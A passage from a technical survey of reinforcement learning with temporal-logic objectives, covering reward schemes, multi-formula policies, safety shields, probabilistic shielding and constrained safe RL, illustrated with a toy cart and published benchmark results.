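2. The agent completes an episode, and the program cuts it into segments at each visit to an accepting state.
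3. For every listed path or cycle c, the program gives each transition in the segment a score of 1/|c| if it belongs to c and has not yet occurred in that segment. Here |c| is the number of transitions in c.
4. It picks the path or cycle with the highest total score and pays the agent those scores as rewards.

The automaton that takes the cart's goals in turn has a cycle of two transitions. The cart earns a reward of ½ for reaching yellow and ½ for reaching green. A cart that finds only yellow gets ½ once, which is enough for it to learn the first half of the cycle.

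The program chooses a cycle only after the episode because some cycles are impossible. In the three-colour example, one cycle in the automaton is shorter because it requires the agent to be in yellow and green at the same time. The automaton permits this, but the regions do not overlap. No real run makes progress along that part of the cycle, so another cycle usually scores higher.

A drawback is that the reward for a step can depend on the agent's later steps in the segment, since they influence which cycle is chosen. The agent's input includes past transitions but cannot include future ones. In three continuous control domains, the method found better formula-satisfying policies than earlier forms of reward shaping did.

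### Training one policy for many formulas

All these methods train an agent for one formula. If a user changes "yellow and green" to "yellow and blue", the agent must be retrained. Since at least 2020, researchers have also trained single policies that can be given a new formula after training.

*DeepLTL* does this by turning the automaton into a list of instructions that look alike for every formula. From the current automaton state, a search finds all the ways to reach a cycle with an accepting state. For each transition along the way, the program writes down the labels that cause it and the labels that would send the automaton somewhere else. For the cart the list is

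reach {y} and avoid {u}, then reach {g} and avoid {u}, and so on for ever.

In training, the agent receives random lists of this kind and learns a policy and a value function for them. Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton, rates every available list with the value function and follows the highest-rated one. The program chooses again each time the automaton changes state.

The objective discounts every step because its designers want efficient behaviour, even if the satisfaction probability drops slightly. The drop can be larger, as in the two corridors from the section on discounting, where the slippery entrance scores higher under this objective even though it leads to red one time in ten and the other corridor is perfectly safe. According to the paper, the method also works with eventual discounting.

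*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sets of labels with short logical formulas. If four facts a, b, c and d can hold in any combination, a transition might occur for the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. A network that receives these as four separate items has to learn what they share, whereas the formula "a and not c" states it directly. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) had introduced this idea in a workshop paper with the same title, using ready-made formula templates and testing the agent in a chess-like environment. The 2026 method, StructLTL, computes the shortest formula with a standard algorithm from circuit design and lets the network take later goals into account.

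StructLTL gives +1 when the agent completes the list and −1 when it does something the list forbids. If we ignore discounting, the value is the probability of success minus the probability of a violation, as with a penalty of C = 1. Jackermeier and colleagues rightly call this value a lower bound on the likelihood of success, but the penalty can give a cautious route a higher value than one that is more likely to succeed.

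### Success rates on finite tasks

Jackermeier and colleagues compared StructLTL with three other methods, including LTL2Action, which feeds the formula itself to a network, and GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time. In the first environment, a robot moves between coloured zones, and all green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the second, a robot carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The rates below are averages over the tasks in each environment, with the lowest and highest task rates in brackets. Each task rate comes from ten training runs with 512 test episodes each.

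| Method | Zones, 8 tasks | Warehouse, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.49 (0.18–0.91) | 0.41 (0.06–0.98) |
| DeepLTL | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 0.77 (0.52–0.99) |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.81 (0.49–1.00) | 0.75 (0.06–0.99) |
| StructLTL | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) |

(In the warehouse, GenZ-LTL ran without its hand-designed simplification of the observations, which does not apply there.)

GenZ-LTL does well except on tasks that require foresight. On the three zone tasks of this kind, it succeeded in 49 to 65 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 to 94 per cent for StructLTL.

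A separate test supports using logical formulas. The agents trained on combinations of at most two facts, such as "holding a crate and in region B", and were then tested on combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes on the six test tasks. DeepLTL succeeded in 70 to 78 per cent on three of them but only 4 to 12 per cent on the other three.

Both methods search the whole automaton before the agent moves. Abate and colleagues avoid this with SemLTL, which uses automaton states that carry formulas describing what remains to be done. The policy receives numbers computed from those formulas, including one that measures how much a label would help. The program treats each "eventually" or "always" part as a separate yes-or-no variable and calculates the share of combinations that make the whole formula true. For ◇y ∧ ◇g the share is ¼. After a visit to yellow only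 ◇g remains, and the share is ½, so the label y counts as progress of +¼. The measure is crude, since it also gives ¼ to ◇r ∧ □¬r, which no run can satisfy.

The experiments used a grid of letters and a robot among coloured zones, with five training runs and 500 episodes per run. "Timeout" means the method had not chosen its first action after 600 seconds.

| Finite tasks | Automaton states (average) | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
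|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, small | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Letters, changing things to avoid | 233 | 0.57 | timeout | 0.99 |
| Letters, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 |
| Letters, reacting to triggers | 300 | 0.74 | timeout | 1.00 |
| Zones, small | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Zones, changing things to avoid | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Zones, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 0.39 | timeout | 0.79 |
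| Zones, reacting to triggers | 107 | 0.74 | timeout | 0.98 |

When DeepLTL can finish its search, it performs as well as SemLTL or slightly better. SemLTL has the advantage of building only the states a run visits, about seven out of 1,162 in the largest case. These results give no reason to prefer SemLTL for formulas as short as the cart's.

### Robots with continuous goals

A robot arm may have to bring a cube to any point in space, so a fixed list of facts such as y and g is not enough. Dividing each of three coordinates into 100 intervals would produce a million facts. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) instead give each kind of fact, such as "the gripper is at (x, y, z)", a small network that takes the coordinates as input. They add these networks to StructLTL, together with a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal.

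The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is higher the closer the agent is to what it should reach and the further it is from what it should avoid. Over an infinite run with ordinary discounting, the terms cancel in pairs and leave −Φ(s₀). That number is the same for every policy, so the extra reward helps the agent explore without changing which policy is best. When an episode terminates, the program sets the last potential to zero so that the cancellation still works.

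The cancellation depends on discounting every step. If only rewarded steps discounted the future, a cart parked next to green for ever would keep η^K times the Φ of its parking place, where K is the number of rewards it had already earned. With a large Φ, parking could look almost as good as finishing the round. A designer who wants both reward-dependent discounting and this kind of guidance has to keep Φ small or discount ordinary steps slightly.

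The extra reward made the greatest difference for a simulated arm that picks up and places cubes. On finite tasks with the arm, StructLTL with the new networks almost never succeeded without this reward, but had success rates between 75.7 and 97.1 per cent with it. Success rates for a pair of drones were between 84.4 and 96.2 per cent. The extra reward brought little or no benefit for a four-legged robot moving between zones, because random exploration finds the goals anyway.

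### What the results for endless tasks measure

For tasks like the cart's, these studies count how often the agent visits an accepting state within a fixed number of steps, instead of reporting a success rate. On the zone tasks where StructLTL completed only a few cycles, it averaged 3.1 to 4.6 per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for DeepLTL and 2.8 to 4.4 for GenZ-LTL. Other tasks have averages in the hundreds, which is natural when the agent has to settle in one place, since every step there can count as a visit.

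The tasks in Abate and colleagues' paper that are most like the cart's require the agent to repeat a sequence of visits forever and always avoid one thing. In the zone environment, SemLTL averaged 2.44 accepting visits and DeepLTL 2.13 ± 1.45, which doesn't establish which is better. DeepLTL timed out on tasks that require the agent to keep reacting to triggers forever, although their automata had only 38 states on average, compared with 83 for finite tasks it had handled. This suggests that the number of routes through an automaton matters more than its size.

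The average number of completed cycles is a poor substitute for the probability of satisfying the formula. An average of three could mean that every episode completes three cycles, or that half complete six and the other half enter the forbidden zone at once. Jackermeier and colleagues also plot violation rates, which were generally lower for StructLTL than for the other methods. But completing three cycles is little evidence that an agent can continue forever without a violation. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of a violation in each cycle gets through three cycles 94 per cent of the time, but through a hundred only 13 per cent of the time.

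### Wrong labels and wrong formulas

All these methods assume that the agent always reads the correct label. That is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a real cart would have to recognise yellow, green and red with a camera, and even small error rates could matter. Both Abate and colleagues and Cloete and colleagues leave unknown or uncertain labels to future work.

If the camera reports green by mistake once in a thousand steps, a cart parked in yellow sees "green" infinitely often, so the automaton accepts its run with probability 1. If only rewarded steps discount the future, parking has a value of 1, the same as a real patrol, and the agent gains nothing by leaving. Ordinary discounting is more robust to this error. At γ = 0.99, with one reward per completed round, the parked cart's return is about 0.1, while a cart that patrols the five-cell track earns about 25.

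False reports of red cause a different problem, because they bring back the pressure to hurry that reward-dependent discounting had removed. If they also occur once in a thousand steps and end the episode, they act like a discount factor of 0.999 on every step. At η = 0.99, a perfectly safe loop then has a value of 0.83 with a goal every 2 steps and 0.09 with a goal every 100 steps.

If the camera misses red at random, the cart still receives the penalty most of the time and can learn from it. A systematic error is worse because if the camera never recognises one shaded patch of red, the cart learns that the patch is safe, and its learned values don't reveal the error.

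The formula can also be wrong. The *DeepLTL* paper points to programs that automatically translate many natural-language instructions into formal ones, but people who know the logic well make mistakes too. The paper on cycle experience replay describes ◇y ∧ ○◇r as "reach the yellow, then the red region", where ○ means "at the next step". The formula does not require that order, because a run that visits red at step 5 and yellow at step 8 satisfies both halves. The intended rule is ◇(y ∧ ○◇r).

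Voloshin and colleagues list x → ◇y as a "response" task, but this formula requires a response only if x holds at the first step. To require a response whenever x holds, the formula should be □(x → ◇y). Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the task in their patrol grid as visiting A and B "in sequence", but □◇A ∧ □◇B allows any order.

The learner cannot detect such mistakes, because the automaton defines success. An agent trained on ◇y ∧ ○◇r could visit red before yellow in every test and still score 100 per cent.

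## Blocking dangerous actions with a shield

With a penalty, the cart usually has to touch red more than once before learning to avoid it. On the five-cell track, two moves lead onto red: left from yellow and right from green. Q-learning stores their values in separate entries, so the cart has to make each move at least once. The crashes then continue for as long as the cart explores. At the two goals, half of all random moves lead onto red, so a cart that picks a random direction one time in twenty crashes about once every 40 goal visits, or about 125 times in 5,000.

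A shield avoids these crashes by checking each action before the cart carries it out.

### Solving a safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training from two automata. One expresses the safety rule, here □¬u. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse description of what can happen after each action. Together they define a game in which the environment picks the next label and the agent then picks an action. The agent wins if the rule is never broken. The standard way to solve such a game is:

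1. Start with all game states in which the rule still holds.
2. Remove every state from which the environment can force the game out of this set, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the remaining set.

Suppose that at each step the cart raises its speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. A cart one cell from red at speed 2 cannot avoid red, because even braking moves it one cell. Step 2 therefore removes this state. The next round removes the state three cells from red at speed 3, because even braking there leads to the state just removed. So when the cart is six cells from red at speed 3, the shield already blocks keeping the speed but allows braking.

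Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The game for this tank has 602 states.

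The abstraction contains no probabilities, so Hasanbeig and colleagues are mistaken in listing this shield among methods that depend on learning transition probabilities. A designer only has to state what can happen, and can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a simulated car that must not hit a wall, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds.

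The guarantee holds only if the abstraction covers everything the environment does. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won, because the agent only has to win in environments that fit the abstraction. From then on the shield allows every action. A cart that slid further than the abstraction permits would lose its protection, so a designer should add a fallback, such as stopping the cart.

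### Offering a list or replacing the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it decides. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passing it on if it is safe and replacing it if it is not. This second kind also works with a policy that no longer learns.

Replacement raises the question of what to write in the Q-table. Suppose the cart is in yellow and proposes "left", which leads to red. The shield carries out "right" instead, the step earns nothing, and the best entry in the blank cell is 10. At γ = 0.9, the target for "right" is 9. There are three options for "left":

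- Punish it, for example with a target of −1. The cart learns to stop proposing "left" without ever touching red.
- Give it the same target as "right". Both entries tend to 9, and the cart may go on proposing "left" for ever, which does no harm while the shield is there.
- Leave it unchanged. If the table started at 25, "left" stays at 25, and the cart proposes it every time.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the first two. They say that even punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

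Punishing the agent for actions the shield replaced also hurt performance in one of their experiments. On a 15-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. The agent could submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield took the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route, while the others settled on worse ones.

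The convergence argument relies on the environment and the shield forming a single MDP. The learner's state must therefore include the shield's state, just as it had to include the outstanding goals, and the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields that reject actions lose their convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning. It proposes a differentiable shield that turns the agent's policy and noisy sensor readings into a safer policy.

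In Alshiekh and colleagues' car experiment, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score about the same. These experiments support the method where the designer can describe the danger exactly, but they provide little evidence about environments in which every useful action carries some risk.

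### Allowing a small risk

The safety game ignores how likely an accident is. If braking can fail at any time, the shield blocks every approach to red, even if the chance of failure is one in a million. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses probabilities instead. For each action, a model checker computes how low the agent can keep the probability of a violation after taking it.

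Suppose three actions leave the cart safe with probabilities 0.98, 0.93 and 0.60. A shield could allow every action whose probability is at least 0.9 times the highest. The threshold is then 0.882, so the shield allows the first two actions and blocks the third.

Jansen and colleagues compare the probabilities of violation, which gives a different result. Their δ-shield allows an action if

δ · (its violation probability) ≤ (lowest violation probability of any action)

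The three violation probabilities are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.40. At δ = 0.9, the second action fails the test because 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063 exceeds 0.02. The second action passes only if δ is at most about 0.29, and the third only if δ is at most 0.05.

Comparing ratios has odd effects at the extremes. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, even one in a million, unless δ is 0. If the only two actions have violation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, it allows both at δ = 0.9. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has a move.

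In the long run, the probability of a violation is often 1 for every action, and the shield could then not tell them apart. Jansen and colleagues therefore look only ten steps ahead. They tested the shield in Pac-Man, after learning from smaller mazes how the ghosts move. The results cover 300 training games per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
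|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Each game ends with a win or a capture, so in the smallest maze the ghosts caught the unshielded agent in about 288 games and the shielded one in about 48. In the largest maze they caught both agents every time, and the shield only delayed the capture long enough for the agent to get a better score. Computing the shield for that maze took about five and a half hours on one processor.

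Jansen and colleagues attribute the captures in the larger mazes to the short lookahead, which does not prevent ghosts from encircling the agent. To save computation, they also analyse each ghost separately and then combine the probabilities, which may contribute to the captures. If the agent is in a corridor with a ghost on each side of it, it could escape either ghost alone by running towards the other, so both separate risks can be zero even though the agent is trapped.

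### How permitted risks add up

A shield that allows small risks can allow them again and again. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Looking further ahead does not always make a shield safer. Suppose the cart can stop at any time, and each step it drives carries a 1 per cent risk. The shield rates an action by assuming that the cart will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Driving one more step and then stopping is safe with probability 0.99, whether the lookahead is 10 steps or 1,000. A shield that requires 0.95 therefore allows every step, even though the risk accumulates as the cart keeps driving.

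In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that a δ-shield cannot guarantee any limit on the total risk. One of their examples amounts to a route with two optional shortcuts, each with a 10 per cent risk, followed by a final stretch with an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. If the limit is 20 per cent, taking one shortcut stays within it, with a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, but taking both raises the total to 27.1 per cent.

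At either shortcut, the δ-shield compares 0.19 with 0.10. It allows both shortcuts if δ is at most 0.526 and blocks both if δ is higher, so no value of δ allows exactly one. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the cart took the first, which the δ-shield does not track.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield, even one that remembers the past, can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy.

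Suppose a coin toss sends the cart into one of two halls. Each hall has a safe door and a door that leads to red, and the risk limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the bad door in only one hall has a risk of exactly 50 per cent, so the shield should not interfere. A policy that takes it in both halls always ends on red. But when the cart heads for the bad door in one hall, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If the shield allows the bad door in both halls, it permits the unsafe policy, and if it blocks the door in either hall, it also blocks an acceptable policy.

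The shield must therefore allocate the permitted risk in advance. Heck and colleagues construct an online shield that does this gradually. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it goes through the choices it blocked and adds each one if even the worst policy then permitted would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because earlier additions can use up the risk that later ones need.

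The shield must not be updated until the episode is over. If it could change while the cart was in the left hall, it would open the bad door there, because the one in the right hall was still closed. If the coin had sent the cart to the right hall, the shield would have opened the bad door there for the same reason. The total risk would therefore be 100 per cent, although each version of the shield was safe on its own.

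The table gives three results for agents trained without regard to safety. The first number is the violation probability, and the percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield uses the difference between two violation probabilities instead of their ratio.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
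| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone delivery, larger | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In the first two tasks, the δ-shield did nothing, although the agent was well over the limit in one of them. In the third, it led to less risk and blocked fewer choices than the online shield. But it offers no guarantee, and a user would have to check each case separately. The online shield's guarantee requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

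### Shielding with unknown probabilities

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), a designer only has to state which transitions are possible, for example that the cart can slip from yellow onto red, and not how likely they are. The program counts the outcomes during training and computes an interval for each probability. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

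If the interval for the probability of an accident runs from 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield uses the 30 and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10 and allows it. At the start, when there is no data, the cautious shield blocks almost every action because it cannot distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones. Narrowing an interval also takes many trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, an estimate within 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires about 1,150 attempts at that one action.

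Brorholt and colleagues therefore let 5 per cent of all moves bypass the shield. The agent picks these moves at random from all actions, including blocked ones. The method reduces accidents during training but does not eliminate them.

In two of their five environments, the results depended strongly on how far ahead the shield looked. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Each pair gives the reward and the probability of an unsafe episode under the final policy, averaged over 100 training runs:

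| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

The shield allows an action if the agent can stay safe over the lookahead with probability at least 0.95. It still allowed the dangerous road at a lookahead of 75, so most of the danger must lie near the end of the road. If the risk were spread evenly, it would have added up to more than 5 per cent after about ten steps, and the shield would have blocked the road at a lookahead of 12 or more. A longer lookahead does help here, because the agent cannot leave the road once it has chosen it.

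Without a shield, the final policy in "gravity" earned a reward of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes. A shield computed from the true probabilities lowered the reward to 19.86 and the share of unsafe episodes to 4.5 per cent. With a lookahead of 100, the adaptive shield was about as safe as that one but earned less than half as much reward, because it had to estimate the probabilities.

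A cautious estimate doesn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft simulation, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered data on it. The route then looked safer than the alternatives only because the program had less data on them, so the shield kept the agent on it.

### Cautious learning

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening's cautious learning method (2020) does not need to be given a model. As Heck and colleagues describe it, the method learns a model along the way and uses it to block actions that would take the agent too close to unsafe states. The blocked zone around the unsafe states is called a safe padding, and it adapts as the agent gains experience. *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) tests the padding on a slippery grid and in Pac-Man, where the agent can observe an area around itself.

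A simple version for the cart would start by assuming one slip in two attempts and update this estimate after every move. After n moves without a slip, the estimated risk is 1/(n + 2). If the limit is 10 per cent, the cart may drive next to red after eight moves elsewhere without a slip. This is sensible if the track is equally slippery everywhere, but if there is ice only beside red, the estimate will be too low there. Keeping a separate estimate for each cell would avoid that, but the cart would then have no data on the icy cell until it got there.

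Cautious learning still requires the agent to recognise danger from a distance. A cart that can read only the label of its own cell learns that a cell is red only by entering it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the safety game to environments without a given model and has a similar limit. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this limit as unavoidable because, when the safe actions depend on the state, an agent needs some prior information about which actions are safe if it is never to take an unsafe one.

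### Staying safe without reaching the goals

A shield for □¬u keeps the cart safe but does not make it visit its goals. Suppose the cart can stand still without risk, but every move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. A classical shield lets the cart roll from the blank cell into yellow, because the cart can stay there safely. The shield then blocks every move out of yellow, since any of them could end on red, so the cart never reaches green. The satisfaction probability on such a track is 0 even without a shield, but with the shield the cart completes no rounds at all.

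If the only route to the goals has a single slippery stretch with a 10 per cent risk, a classical shield lowers the highest satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 0. A probabilistic shield with a limit of 10 per cent allows the cart to cross, but the designer again has to decide how much risk to accept for the task, as when choosing the size of a penalty.

Jansen and colleagues suggest weakening the shield when the agent stops making progress, and restoring it afterwards. That works if the shield was too strict, but if the agent is stuck because the only way forward is dangerous, weakening the shield leads it into that danger.

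If a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, a classical shield based on an exact abstraction never blocks its actions, because a blocked action would give the policy a positive probability of touching red. The shield can also simplify the rewards. In the two corridors from the section on discounting, it blocks the slippery entrance, and the cart then takes the safe corridor even with ordinary discounting and no penalty.

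The cart still needs the goal rewards to learn to visit its goals repeatedly. The shield lets it through a one-way door into a hall with yellow but no green, because there is no red behind the door. No finite run violates □◇g, so there is never a step at which a shield has to force the cart towards green. Adding a deadline, such as "visit green at least every 100 steps", makes the requirement a safety property, which a shield can enforce by blocking any move that would make the next visit too late.

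### Keeping the shield after training

Under a preemptive shield, the agent never tries a blocked action, so that action's entry in the Q-table keeps its starting value. If the table starts at 0 and every step gives a reward of −1, the entries for allowed actions become negative and the blocked actions have the highest values. Once someone removes the shield, the cart drives onto red at the first opportunity.

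The shield is therefore part of the finished controller. It needed little computing time in the published tests. Heck and colleagues' online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, including the simulation, on models with up to 87,000 states. Keeping the model accurate is harder. If the cart's brakes wear down after training, a shield computed for new brakes will allow speeds at which the cart can no longer stop before red.

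## Continuing to learn after a violation

A shield built from a wrong model, or one that permits small risks, will sometimes let the cart touch red. Most methods described so far end the training episode at that point. The alternative is to let the cart drive on and keep learning.

### What ending the episode discards

If every episode ends when the cart first touches red, the cart cannot learn how to reverse off a red cell or whether braking there would limit the damage. If it slides onto red after training, its table has no useful entries for that situation.

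Ending episodes early also skews the data towards their first steps. If an exploring cart touches red with probability 0.02 at each step, only 1.8 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰) of its episodes last 200 steps, so it learns little about a green region that far away. On the five-cell track, a randomly moving cart lasts four steps on average. A designer with a simulator can compensate by starting some episodes in later states or on red, but somebody has to carry a physical cart to those positions.

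The argument for stopping is that once the cart has touched red, every continuation violates □¬u equally, so under the formula, driving back to yellow is worth no more than staying on red for ever.

This argument covers the rewards but not the movements. If the cart leaves red and later drives from yellow to the blank cell, a program with counterfactual replay can store that step under "green next", as if no violation had happened. Stopping the episode therefore loses useful data for this program, but not for plain Q-learning, which would only update entries for the sink.

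### Giving the cart a reason to leave red

Continued learning can change what the cart does on red only if some futures from there have higher returns than others. The simplest way to ensure this is to take u out of the automaton, compile □◇y ∧ □◇g alone, and give a penalty of 1 for every step on red. A cart that leaves after one step then receives a total penalty of 1, a cart that stays for 50 steps receives 50, and either can earn goal rewards again afterwards.

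Whether that ranking makes sense depends on whether the damage can be undone. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, separate reversible violations from irreversible ones. A building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C can cool down again. An aircraft that crashes cannot resume its route, so any fuel it saved no longer matters. The cart should therefore learn to get off red if red is a painted line, but there is nothing further to learn if red is a cliff edge.

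### Declaring a label that is not true

Cai and colleagues keep the whole formula but let the agent break it at a price. In their relaxed product, each action has two parts, a physical move and a label for the automaton to read. The declared label need not be the true one. The violation cost is the smallest number of facts that would have to change for the true label to allow the same automaton transition. (When labels are themselves uncertain, they also weight the cost by the label's probability.)

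On red, the true label is {u}. The cart can declare an empty label for a penalty of 1, which keeps the automaton out of the sink. Each further step on red adds another penalty of 1, so the cart has an incentive to leave, and it can still earn goal rewards. If a wall blocks the way to green, the cart can keep visiting yellow and declare {g} once per round. With the accepting frontier alone, the cart had no incentive to return to yellow.

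The reward at each step is r for an outstanding goal minus β times the violation cost. Cai and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameters, a policy with the highest return satisfies the acceptance condition of the relaxed product. As a second priority, they want the policy to reduce violations. But false declarations also count towards acceptance, so the theorem does not guarantee that the cart visits goals it could have reached.

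One of their experiments uses r = 10 and β = 8. With these values on the five-cell track, a cart that makes only true declarations receives a reward of 10 every two steps. A cart that shuttles between yellow and the blank cell, declaring {g} whenever it is in the blank cell, receives 10 + (10 − 8) = 12 every two steps and never visits green. The truthful plan is better only if β exceeds 10. But if a wall blocks green, β has to stay below 20, or shuttling yields a negative total reward and the cart stops visiting yellow too. The simulated robot in that experiment visited all three of its base stations, which the reward as printed does not explain.

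In another experiment, possible obstacles surrounded one station. The robot risked visiting it when obstacles were unlikely and skipped it when they were likely. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs can be unsafe and suggest splitting the task between two automata, a standard one for hard rules and a relaxed one for soft rules. For the cart, □¬u would go into the standard automaton. Touching red would then lead to a sink again, and the relaxed automaton could not repair the run.

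### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained optimisation keeps the two quantities apart. The agent maximises its expected goal return J_r subject to a limit d on its expected safety cost J_c:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to maximise J_r − λJ_c and adjust the weight λ during training. The program raises λ while J_c is above the limit d and lowers it while J_c is below. The designer chooses d, which has a plain meaning, instead of setting λ by hand.

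The search has the same weakness as fixed penalties. In the earlier example, the learner chooses between a bold policy (0.90 success, 0.10 danger), a careful one (0.30 and 0.05) and standing still, with a limit of 0.05 on danger. The weight settles around 9, where the bold policy and standing still are equally good, and the learner can keep switching between them forever. The average danger over training may then be within the limit even if the final policy exceeds it.

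### One bad run in a hundred

The effect of the limit also depends on what J_c counts. Suppose one policy touches red 50 times in one run out of 100 and never in the other 99, while a second policy touches red exactly once in half of its runs. Both average 0.5 violations per run, so both satisfy or violate the same limit on the expected number. But the probability of any violation in a run is 1 per cent for the first policy and 50 per cent for the second.

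Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that connects the two measures:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E(number of violations)

So limiting the expected number of violations to 0.01 guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most 1 per cent. The limit is stricter than necessary, because it rules out the first policy, whose probability of violation is exactly 1 per cent. Discounting the count breaks the guarantee, because late violations then count for less, as late penalties do. At γ = 0.99, a cart that always touches red once, at step 500, stays within the limit of 0.01 but violates the rule in every run.

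Averaging over time is also too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of staying safe throughout a run with the average probability of being safe at each step. It notes that a high average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. If every run lasts 1,000 steps and touches red once, the average is 0.999 even though no run is safe throughout.

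If the episode ends at the first violation, each run has a violation count of 0 or 1, so without discounting the expected count equals the probability of a violation. If the episode continues, the two can differ, and the designer has to choose which to limit. Limiting the expected count gives the cart an incentive to leave red, because every touch adds to the count, but the expected count doesn't measure the probability that □¬u holds. Limiting the probability of a violation does constrain that directly, but touches after the first don't change whether the run has violated □¬u, so the cart has no incentive to leave.

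Schmid and colleagues show that requiring a minimum probability of success can also favour policies that fail deliberately. In their smallest example, one action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success rate is 25 per cent. The policy with the lowest average cost picks between the two at random with equal probability, so it chooses certain failure in half its runs. The researchers propose counting only the costs of safe runs, which removes the advantage of failing deliberately. For a simulated delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 0.6, this lowered the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7.

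The cart must satisfy a constraint while revisiting its goals forever. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for a problem of this kind, assuming the learner can sample any state and action from a simulator. It leaves multiple constraints and general ω-regular objectives, which include all LTL formulas, to future work.

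### Learning the lowest safety margin

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, replace the count with a minimum. Their method, ACQL, reads a safety condition for each automaton state from the transitions that lead into a rejecting sink. For the cart, the condition is "not red". A function c measures by how much the condition holds, for example as the distance to red, and becomes negative on red. The safety value of an action is the expected lowest margin from then on:

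Q^c(s, a) = E( min over all later steps of c )

A run's score is its lowest margin, so a run with margins 3, 1, −2, 4 scores −2. In each state, the agent considers only the actions whose safety value is above 0 and takes the one with the highest goal value. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the highest safety value.

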